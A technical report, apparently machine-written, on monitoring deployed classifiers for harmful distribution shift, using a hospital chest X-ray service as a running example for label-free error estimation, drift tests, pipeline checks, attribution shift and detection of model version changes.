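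Their proposed testing sequence has a weakness like that of requesting labels only after an anomaly. They test performance only if an earlier test finds a statistically significant change in the data, and they acknowledge that such tests can have little power with high-dimensional inputs such as images. The hospital should therefore schedule the performance test independently of the test for changes in the data.

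False-alarm guarantees don't protect against bad labels. In the earlier example, random labelling mistakes raised the measured error rate from 6% to 8.6%. A valid sequential test against the 8% limit would eventually raise an alarm, after about 250 days on average at 50 labels a day.

The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of sustained performance than Dolin and colleagues suggest when they recommend a one-sided test for excessive decline. The test starts from the hypothesis that performance is acceptable, and a small sample would hardly ever be enough to reject it. To support its claim, the hospital needs an upper bound on the error rate that is below 8%, which it can calculate from the same labels by betting in the opposite direction. If the true rate is 6%, getting the bound below 8% takes about 1,000 labels on average, or 20 days.

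## Estimating errors when no labels arrive

The tests described so far for a rise in errors need at least a few true labels, which can take months to arrive. In the meantime, an organisation has only the new inputs and the classifier's answers and scores. Several methods use these to estimate the current error rate quickly and at little cost. Each method depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

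### Why inputs alone cannot identify the error rate

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier marks an image as abnormal whenever it shows a certain shadow. At release, 170 of every 1,000 images show the shadow. Some months later, 310 do, and nobody has labelled the new images. The table gives two explanations that fit this increase equally well.

| Situation | Shadow (marked abnormal) | No shadow (marked normal) | Errors |
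|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 80 ill, 90 healthy | 20 ill, 810 healthy | 110 (11%) |
| Now, under label shift | 240 ill, 70 healthy | 60 ill, 630 healthy | 130 (13%) |
| Now, under covariate shift | 146 ill, 164 healthy | 17 ill, 673 healthy | 181 (18.1%) |

Suppose a shadow associated with a disease starts to appear in more of the images a classifier receives. Under label shift, this is because the disease has become more common, while ill patients are as likely to have the shadow as before. Under covariate shift, the shadow itself has become more common, and a patient who has it is as likely to be ill as before. The images and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases. If concept shift is also possible, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

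This example simplifies one from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In the original, the inputs of the two classes follow two bell curves. They proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, unlabelled data identify its accuracy only when the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P(y|x), the relation between inputs and true labels.

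To prove this, suppose two different relations between inputs and classes both fit the labelled reference data, the new inputs and the assumptions. Wherever the two relations differ, a classifier could pick a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. It would then make more errors under the first relation, but its inputs and answers would be identical under both, so no calculation on them could determine which error rate is correct.

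Garg and colleagues also state, slightly too strongly, that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier in their example. The two rates are equal if the classes are equally common at release and the boundary lies halfway between them. They are nearly equal in the X-ray service. If the share of images marked abnormal rose from 40% to 57.5% and the monitor used only these marks, it would estimate an error rate of 6.5% under label shift and 6.4% under covariate shift.

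### Reweighting the reference set

A hospital that is willing to assume one kind of shift can reuse its labelled reference set. Importance weighting, which WATCH applies to its p-values, can also estimate the current risk. Under covariate shift, the formula is

R(now) = E[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = P(x now) / P(x reference),

where the average runs over the reference set. Suppose bedside images rise from a quarter of the total to a half. Each bedside image in the reference set gets a weight of 2 and every other image a weight of 2/3. The estimated error rate is 0.25 × 2 × 12% + 0.75 × 2/3 × 4% = 8%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5% to 9.5%, because the reference set holds only 500 bedside images.

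The interval is valid only if the classifier still errs on 12% of bedside images and 4% of the rest. The reference set must also contain every kind of image that now arrives. If the hospital buys a new type of scanner, reweighting the reference set cannot make it represent that scanner's images.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class, w(y) = P(y now) / P(y reference). The hospital does not know the current share of abnormal images, q, but it can work it out from the share that the classifier marks as abnormal, m:

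q = (m − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

If m is 57.5%, then q is (0.575 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.075 − 0.05) = 60%, and the estimated error rate is 0.6 × 7.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 6.5%. Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift extends this calculation to any number of classes.

A pipeline fault can look like covariate shift and make the weighted estimate inaccurate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. The weighted estimate was off by 0.01 after a simulated change in customers' behaviour, but by 0.16 after a simulated failure that set some customers' recorded activity to zero. In the second case, an estimate that assumed no change would have been off by only 0.09.

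### Averaging the classifier's confidence

The classifier's own scores offer a simpler estimate. Its confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to the class it chose, so an X-ray with a score of 0.1 counts as normal with a confidence of 0.9. The estimated error rate is one minus the average confidence:

error(now) ≈ 1 − (1/n) Σ cᵢ, with cᵢ = maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ).

This works if the scores are well calibrated on the new images. Many neural networks are overconfident, so developers usually recalibrate them first. The most common technique, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on the reference set, but the match is not guaranteed to hold when the distribution of images shifts.

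A variant called difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy at release. If the X-ray classifier had 97% average confidence and 94% accuracy on the reference set, and its average confidence has dropped to 95%, its estimated accuracy is 94% − 2% = 92%. This assumes that the classifier remains overconfident by three percentage points.

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explain that confidence often remains too high because it mainly reflects how close an input lies to the boundary between classes, not how much the input differs from the training data. An image unlike anything in the training set may still get a high score because it lies far from the boundary. They therefore measure the distance from each new image to its 25 nearest training images in the network's internal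 representation. If an image is further away than 99% of the validation images, they count it as an error, whatever its confidence.

Adding this check reduced estimation error by a median of 27% across 13 tasks, compared with the best method at the time. But a hospital that can only send images to a supplier's server has no access to the internal representation, so the supplier would have to run the check.

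### Counting answers below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues introduced, needs only the classifier's scores. It picks a confidence level t such that the share of reference cases below t equals the reference error rate. The estimate is the share of new cases below the same level:

error(now) ≈ (1/n) Σ 1[cᵢ < t].

In the X-ray service, the classifier made 120 errors on the 2,000 reference images, so the hospital chooses t such that exactly 120 of the 2,000 images fall below it. Over the next 20 days, the classifier reads 20,000 images, and 1,800 fall below t. The estimated error rate is 1,800 / 20,000, or 9%, which is above the hospital's limit of 8%.

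Of the 120 images with confidence below t, perhaps 70 were wrong and 50 were right, while another 50 errors had confidence above t. The method gives the right error count on the reference set because the number of correct answers below t equals the number of errors above it, and it will do so on new images only if those two numbers are still equal.

The 9% estimate is also less precise than a sample of 20,000 suggests, because the level t depends on only 120 errors. If the classifier's true error rate at release was 5%, t should have been slightly lower and the estimate would have been about 7.5%. If the true rate was 7%, t should have been slightly higher and the estimate would have been about 10.5%. So even if the balance holds, the hospital cannot be sure the classifier has exceeded its limit.

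Concept shift can make the estimate wrong without changing the scores. Suppose radiologists start counting small healed scars as abnormal, and 4% of the images show such scars and nothing else abnormal. The classifier still marks these images as normal with high confidence, as it did before. Because the scores have not changed, 1,200 of the next 20,000 images fall below t and the estimate is 6%. The true error rate is 10%, because 800 answers that used to be right are now wrong. Average confidence would also miss this change, as would any other method that uses only the images and scores.

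Garg and colleagues proved that their method estimates accuracy correctly in one simple setting, where the classifier uses one feature that always indicates the class and another that is only correlated with it, such as a marker that technicians place mostly on images of very ill patients. If only the correlation between marker and illness changes, the estimate converges on the true accuracy as data accumulate. The estimate can be too high if the informative feature also changes, for example because clear-cut cases become rarer.

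In 2022 the method was two to four times as accurate as its predecessors on benchmark datasets. That ranking is out of date, but one weakness found in those tests still matters. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, the estimates for one network were off by about 4 percentage points when the test photographs showed familiar subgroups, and by about 11 points when each class contained new ones.

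### Agreement between models

A developer can also train the same type of model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, and use the share of new inputs on which the two models agree as an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy(now) ≈ (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = g′(xᵢ)].

If the two models agree on 93% of this month's X-rays, the estimated error rate is 7%. But an error that both models make counts as a correct answer. The method also requires the training data, which hospitals that buy a classifier rarely have.

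A more cautious approach looks for the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023 to train a "critic", a second model that agrees with the classifier on reference inputs as often as possible and disagrees on new inputs as often as possible. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give the resulting bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error(now) ≤ error(reference) + [disagreement(now) − disagreement(reference)] + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm),

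where n is the number of reference cases and m the number of new ones. The bound assumes that the relation between inputs and true labels has not changed, and that the critic's extra disagreement on the new inputs is at least as large as that of the true labels. The second assumption is plausible because the critic is built to disagree, whereas nature is not.

Mishra and Liu improve the critic by discouraging it from disagreeing about new inputs that resemble reference inputs. In their tests, the bounds became tighter and remained reliable, but they would still be too loose for the X-ray service. With 2,000 reference images, 20,000 new images and δ = 5%, the square-root term is 5.5 percentage points. Even with no extra disagreement, the bound would be 11.5%, so the hospital could not use it to claim an error rate of at most 8%. To reduce the square-root term to 2 percentage points, the hospital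 would need about 15,000 labelled reference images, however many new images it had.

### Help from a general model

A second model with different training may not share the classifier's blind spots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the classifier with a general image model such as CLIP, which learned from a wide range of captioned images. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

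1. Rescale the general model's probabilities so that they are, on average, as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. Mix the two sets of probabilities for each input, with weights proportional to each model's confidence: p* = αp + (1 − α)p′, where α = c / (c + c′).
3. Measure how well the classifier agrees with the mixture: s = Σⱼ pⱼ p*ⱼ.
4. Choose a threshold for s on labelled data, as in average thresholded confidence, and count the new inputs at or below it.

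Suppose the classifier puts a 90% probability on "abnormal" and the general model 60%. Then α is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, the mixture puts 78% on "abnormal", and s is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.72. If the general model instead puts 60% on "normal", s drops to 0.66, and the image is more likely to count as an error.

On 18 benchmark tests, FRAP was off by an average of 6.53 percentage points with CLIP as the general model and 7.32 with SigLIP, compared with 6.72 for the best competing method. The gain is therefore small and depends on the general model. FRAP also assumes covariate shift. A hospital with even a few hundred true labels would do better to use them to correct the second model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues do, than to rely on the mixture.

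### A sequential alarm based on predicted errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapt the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas to unlabelled data. They train a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each input. These predictions can be poor as long as they separate inputs with large errors from the rest. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while ensuring that at most a fifth of flags are false.

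Suppose that in the X-ray service the second model flags 100 of the 2,000 reference images, of which 80 are real errors and 20 are not. Its false flags make up 1% of all images. If it later flags 7% of the new images, and false flags still make up at most 1%, then at least 6% of the new images are errors. In general, the lower bound on the current share of errors is

L = (share flagged now) − (share falsely flagged in the reference set) − margins for sampling error.

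The margin for the new data comes from a confidence sequence, so the software can check after every image. The software raises an alarm when L exceeds an upper bound on the reference error rate plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, provided false flags are no more common among the new cases so far than in the reference set. A noisier scanner could break this condition if the second model flagged many grainy images that the classifier read correctly.

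This test is cautious because it counts only the errors that the second model catches. In the example, L is at most 6%, which does not exceed the reference error rate of 6%. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a more sensitive version, which they use in their main experiments. It compares L with the share of reference images that were both flagged and wrong, which is 4% here. Its guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because it could set off an alarm when the classifier is no worse. This could happen if the second model caught all the errors instead of two thirds of them, which would raise the share of images correctly flagged as errors from 4% to 6%.

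They first tested the method on photographs of faces, with a network that does badly on blond men. When many more blond men began to appear in the stream, the new test raised an alarm much sooner than one that averaged the predicted errors. They also created more than 7,000 shifts in four tabular datasets and counted a shift as harmful if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The new test caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The test based on averages caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

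The most realistic experiment used US census data. The researchers trained a classifier on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from the other states from 2014 to 2018. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, and they came on average about 430 cases after the shift. But the test missed 52% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a classifier still worked.

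### Monitoring deterioration by disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for inputs on which the training data leave the right answer open. The last layer of their classifier holds a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of fixed numbers, so the software can draw many slightly different versions of each answer. Their method, D3M, then works as follows:

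1. Take a random batch of m reference inputs and draw K sets of answers. For each set, calculate the share of answers that differ from the classifier's normal ones, and record the largest share, φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ].
2. Repeat this many times to learn how φ varies when nothing has changed.
3. Calculate φ for a batch of m new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is among the highest 10%, say, of the reference values.

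The last two steps need neither true labels nor the original training data. Detectron, an earlier method, needs the training data to retrain models during monitoring. The table below shows the share of deteriorations that D3M and Detectron detected for each data source, with batches of 10 and 50 cases.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
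| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 24% | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs, new collection | 40% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results varied widely on the heart data, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs at 50 cases. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

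The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of D3M, with two classes and no concept shift. This version searches all models that do well on the reference data for the one that disagrees most with the classifier, whereas D3M itself draws random answers. Given enough cases, false alarms stay near the chosen level as long as disagreement has not increased. The guarantee concerns disagreement rather than error, but Nguyen and colleagues show that a rise in error implies a rise in disagreement, provided that the true labelling rule is among the models searched.

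Their argument for the reverse does not work. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, meaning the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ and the condition can never hold. An alarm therefore means that the classifier's performance on the new inputs is uncertain, not that it has fallen.

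D3M also does not protect against the false alarms that build up over repeated checks. The method needs its special last layer, so a hospital could not add it to a classifier it can only query, though a supplier could build it into a product.

### How accurate the estimates are

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of confidence-based estimates, reported in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They compared four existing methods with class-by-class versions of the same methods under 197 shifts. Most of the shifts were artificial distortions of small photographs, but seven were collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions.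 The table shows the average gap between estimated and true values, in percentage points.

| Measure | Existing methods | Class-by-class versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| F1 score | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of each class found) | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 31.2 | 27.0 |

The best class-by-class method estimated accuracy to within 2.9 points on average. But the X-ray hospital's plan allows the miss rate to rise by only two points. A sensitivity estimate that is typically off by 15 points would be useless for checking that limit.

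Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures by how closely they tracked true accuracy across many test sets. The best measures combined confidence with the spread of answers over the classes, since an inaccurate classifier often puts most inputs into a few classes. The most reliable was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which is high when answers are both confident and varied. However, even a perfect classifier gives less varied answers when one class becomes very common, as in an outbreak, which lowers the norm. Converting any such measure into an error rate also requires labelled test sets to fit its relation to accuracy.

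The same weakness affects methods based on optimal transport. These estimate errors from how much probability must be moved to make the classifier's predictions match the class frequencies of the training data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), such a method was less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the predicted classes, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. Roschewitz and Glocker expect these methods to do well if class frequencies stay the same, but warn that they might fail if class frequencies change.

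If a hospital knows what is about to change, such as when it plans to buy new scanners, it can simulate the change on images that already have labels. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports such tests on chest X-rays, with simulated changes of scanner and of the patient's recorded sex. The simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the strongest conventional baseline. The tests were less good at ranking the changes by severity (Kendall's τ of 0.49). This approach is less suited to unexpected changes.

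### Supporting a claim or prompting labels

An error estimate made without labels can support an assurance claim for a while if the hospital knows what has changed and its reference set covers the change. Suppose a new ward raises the share of bedside images from 25% to 30%. The machines are the same, the data feed passes its checks, and radiologists have not changed their definition of "abnormal". Importance weighting gives an error rate of 6.4%, with an upper limit of about 7.5%, which still supports the claim that the error rate is at most 8%. The assurance case should record the assumptions behind this estimate, and the next audit should test them.

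The 9% estimate from thresholded confidence rests on an assumption with no independent support, and the hospital's margin of two points is smaller than the typical error of such estimates. The estimate is a good reason to collect labels faster, but not to withdraw the classifier. If the error rate has risen to 10%, labelling 200 random images a day instead of 50 would cut the average time before a sequential test raises an alarm from 24 days to six.

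A low error estimate does not justify labeling fewer images. In the healed-scar example, the thresholded-confidence estimate would have stayed at 6% indefinitely, while the routine audit of 50 images a day would probably have revealed the problem within about a month.

The hospital can judge how far to trust a method by comparing each month's estimate with that month's audit. With 1,500 labels, the audit is accurate to about 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of three points would stand out. A year of close agreement is evidence that the method works under the kinds of change that occurred that year, but it doesn't test the method on a new scanner or a new definition. A lender can store its estimates and make the same comparison once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. An organisation that never obtains labels cannot make this comparison, so it has no basis for using the estimates as evidence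 of accuracy, however stable they look.

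## Checks on inputs, data pipelines, explanations and model versions

Even a correct estimate that errors have risen does not identify the cause. In the X-ray hospital, it could be a new ward, a broken data feed or a new version of the classifier, and each needs a different response. The hospital can narrow down the cause by checking the inputs, the data pipeline, the classifier's explanations and its version. It can easily run most of these checks every day without new labels. The checks do not measure the error rate, so an alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove harm.

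### Comparing new inputs with the reference set

The simplest check compares one feature at a time, such as the average brightness of an image. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F_ref(x) is the share of reference images with a brightness of at most x, and F_new(x) is the same share among the new images. With n reference images, m new ones and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test detects a change if D exceeds about 1.36 √((n + m) / nm).

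This limit falls as the samples grow, so with large samples the test can flag changes too small to matter. The table shows how far the average has to move before D reaches the limit, if brightness follows a bell curve.

| Images in each set | Limit on D | Shift in average brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.34 standard deviations |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The test checks only whether the two sets come from exactly the same distribution, and over months of ordinary hospital work they almost never do. The hospital should therefore also decide in advance the smallest D worth investigating, say 0.1. It also has to allow for the number of features, since testing 20 features every week at the 5% level produces one false alarm a week on average.

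Testing features separately misses changes in how they combine. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, drew 50,000 pairs of uncorrelated values and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two features found nothing (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), because each feature on its own had the same distribution as before. A joint test can detect such a change. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), converts each input into a list of numbers φ(x) and measures the distance between the two averages:

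MMD² = ‖mean φ(reference) − mean φ(new)‖².

To get a p-value, the software pools the two sets, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19, with a delay, while the classifier's average AUC over 14 findings barely changed. In other experiments, the samples were too small for the test to work well. When the researchers raised the share of male patients, sets of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1. Sets of 4,000, which the X-ray service would need four days to collect,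 gave one below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but the drift they detected looks harmless if AUC is what matters. They make a better case for using drift tests to decide when to label new cases and to check that an audit sample still resembles the current patients.

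The hospital can also monitor the classifier's scores, which requires neither labels nor access to the images. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that compares the classifier's confidence in a window of recent cases with a baseline. In one experiment, a network was trained on small photographs with one class left out, and that class was then mixed into the stream. The confidence distribution barely changed when the class made up 4% of the stream, but from 7% the test detected the change in at least half of the runs. The paper also describes a version that checks after every case, but it fixes the chance of a false alarm for each check, not over the whole period. At 0.1% per image, the X-ray service would have one false alarm a day on average.

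Scores are worth comparing separately for each device. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial classifier on 22,673 mammograms from three devices and found large differences between them. A shift can also appear as soon as a classifier goes live. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but that a trial deployment at 12 sites revealed a shift that required new thresholds.

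### Alarms for changes the classifier ignores

A test on inputs can raise an alarm for a change that does not affect the classifier's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each network's last layer calculates 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal numbers, and some changes to those numbers cancel out in every sum. The researchers applied such changes, in three sizes, to the internal numbers for 2,000 images. All the outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places, but an MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases. A test on five of the outputs raised none.

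The researchers also distorted the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or rotating them. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions, and the test on outputs for 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, the researchers measured the change in the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of this change. The internal numbers predicted it no better than assuming that every distortion did the same average damage. For losses in AUC, however, an MMD signal from the internal numbers ranked best. The hospital should therefore choose a warning signal that suits the measure in its assurance claim. Both classifiers had fallen short of the researchers' minimum AUC of 0.75 for these images, so the rankings may differ for a better classifier.

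### Novelty tests on single inputs

Comparing whole sets of images will not catch one knee X-ray that somebody sends to the chest service by mistake. A novelty test scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. One such score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the network's internal representation of the image, μ is the average over the training images and Σ is their covariance. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training images hardly vary.

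If the hospital sets aside every image that scores higher than 99% of the reference set, it will set aside about ten ordinary images a day out of 1,000. If one knee X-ray also arrives and the test catches it, ten of the 11 alerts are false. Radiologists can look through 11 images quickly, and a rise to 30 a day would suggest a wider shift.

The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for a novelty score. Ackerman and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a network recognised a photograph of a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers added noise to the photograph, the network called it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. Novelty tests also have limits, because no method can recognise every kind of unfamiliar data, according to proofs cited by Mougan and colleagues. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues therefore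 recommend testing the monitors themselves before release. The hospital could feed its novelty test knee X-rays, inverted images and blurred images, and record which ones the test misses.

### Missing, stale and inconsistent data

A drift test may show that recorded values have changed, but not whether the patients changed or only the records. Checking the data pipeline can often resolve this. Leest and colleagues list six common faults and the information needed to detect each one.

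| Fault | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Share of blanks before the software fills them in | Patients' ages are blank |
| Failed join | Share of records with no match in another table | A new patient number cuts the link to test results |
| Stale snapshot | Age of the stored summary | Weekly totals are two weeks old |
| Event lag | Delay between an event and its processing | The last 20 minutes of readings are absent |
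| Changed mapping | Output values for the same source values | An old diagnosis code now means something else |
| Mixed software versions | Share of records that each version processed | Half the records use a new unit of measurement |

The pipeline has to record blanks and failed joins before it fills the gaps. Many pipelines replace a missing value with zero or an average, and afterwards nobody can tell a filled-in zero from a real one. Stale data is even harder to spot from the values, because two-week-old totals look normal, but a timestamp shows how old they are.

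A fault that affects many records can still do little harm. Leest and colleagues simulated five faults over twelve weeks in their model for predicting which customers would leave a music service. In week 6, the link to customer profiles failed for a substantial share of records. This was the most widespread fault, but repairing it would barely have improved the model. A changed payment code mattered more, so it should have been repaired first.

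### Changes in explanations

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the input features. In a sepsis model, for example, it might assign 0.2 of a patient's score to a fast pulse and 0.1 to a high temperature. The most popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the patient's features one at a time and notes how far the prediction moves. A feature's attribution is its average effect over all possible orders:

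Sⱼ = Σ [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

where p is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets T that leave out feature j, and v(T) is the expected prediction when only the features in T are known. The attributions add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. If the model simply adds up independent features, the formula reduces to Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. With a weight of 0.01 per heartbeat per minute and an average pulse of 80, a pulse of 100 gets an attribution of 0.2.

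To monitor a classifier, Mougan and colleagues compare the attributions for new inputs with those for older ones:

1. Calculate the attributions for a validation set and for the new inputs.
2. Train a second, simple classifier to tell from the attributions which set an input came from.
3. Measure its AUC on inputs it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that the attributions have not changed noticeably, and a higher value indicates an explanation shift.
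4. Look at the second classifier's weights to see which features changed most.

In the experiment with correlated features, tests on the attributions detected the change with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, although tests on the separate features had found nothing. The attribution tests worked because the model had learned to multiply the two features. If the model had only added them, each attribution would have depended on a single feature, and the same tests would have missed the change. In another experiment, the researchers took a feature that had no bearing on the outcome and shifted it by one standard deviation. A test on that feature detected the shift, but the predictions and attributions showed no significant change, so testing the attributions avoided an unnecessary alarm.

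A further experiment used a model that adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The researchers then swapped the two ranges. The first feature's average attribution rose by one and the second's fell by one, so the change appeared in the attributions but not in the distribution of predictions. But if the true outcome is still the sum of the two features, the model is as accurate as before, so an explanation shift, like an input shift, can be harmless.

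Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Of the 2018 populations they tested, California's attributions were closest to the originals and Puerto Rico's were furthest, differing mainly in citizenship status. They did not relate these distances to accuracy. The method cannot detect concept shift, because attributions depend only on the model and its inputs. All the experiments used tabular data, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work for images such as X-rays.

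*ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain changes in the average prediction instead of single predictions. Suppose 25% of X-rays are taken at the bedside, and the classifier marks 60% of these and a third of the others as abnormal, or 40% overall. The bedside share then rises to 40%, and more bedside images show fluid, so the classifier marks 70% of them as abnormal. The overall share marked abnormal rises to 48%. The method averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could be applied, attributing 4.75 points of the increase to the larger share of bedside images and 3.25 to the extra fluid. For neural networks, the method explains a simpler substitute model, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the network.

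### How explanations can mislead

An attribution can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model reads only the pulse from a bedside monitor, but the records also contain the pulse from a wristband, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. For a patient two standard deviations above average on both, the "observational" Shapley value assigns 60% of the effect to the monitor and 40% to the wristband, because the wristband's reading helps to predict the monitor's. The "interventional" Shapley value assigns nothing to the wristband, but calculating it involves testing the model on combinations of values that may never occur in real patients.

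*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls the observational version "true to the data" and the interventional version "true to the model", and notes that only the interventional version guarantees an attribution of zero for a feature that does not affect the prediction. Mougan and colleagues used the observational version for their tree-based models. Their irrelevant feature caused no false alarm because it was unrelated to the other features, but such unrelated features are rare in patient records. A monitoring plan should state which version it uses, because switching between them would look like an explanation shift.

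Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite research showing that explanations are often misleading and that an adversary can manipulate them. Kore and colleagues cite a growing body of statistical work that disputes the use of Shapley values to explain features. A change in attributions can suggest a cause, such as a wristband that has stopped sending data, but the hospital should confirm it by changing that input and rerunning the classifier.

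### Rerunning a fixed set of inputs

If the same images get different answers, the classifier or the system that runs it must have changed. The X-ray plan therefore reruns 50 stored images every day. This check is useful because suppliers can change their classifiers. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) submitted the same labelled data to commercial classifiers in 2020 and again in 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 comparisons, and sometimes it fell. An IBM speech service's accuracy fell by 7% on one set of spoken digits, partly because the service had begun to misrecognise "four" as "five".

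They recommend comparing confusion matrices, which count the inputs in each combination of true and predicted class, because accuracy would stay the same if a new X-ray classifier made 50 fewer false positives and 50 more false negatives. Rerunning a large set of inputs can be expensive if the supplier charges for every query. Their method samples more heavily from the kinds of input on which the answers vary most, and it needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling.

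Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, extended the comparison to 2022 and also measured the share of inputs whose predicted class stayed the same:

overlap = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ, then) = f(xᵢ, now)].

On another set of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's service rose by 4% in a year, but 20.6% of its answers changed, so the update probably introduced new errors while correcting old ones. Over the same year, the confidence of Microsoft's service rose by 31.7% on inputs whose class had not changed, but its accuracy fell by 1.5%. A company that sent low-confidence answers to a person would have sent fewer after this update, even though the service had become slightly less accurate.

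A classifier's scores can reveal small changes that don't show up in its predicted classes. If a new version changes the class of 2% of X-rays, a test on 50 randomly chosen images has a 36% chance of including none of them, but the scores of many images will probably have moved. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used scores to monitor language models, which choose each next word much as a classifier chooses among thousands of classes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed a change. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

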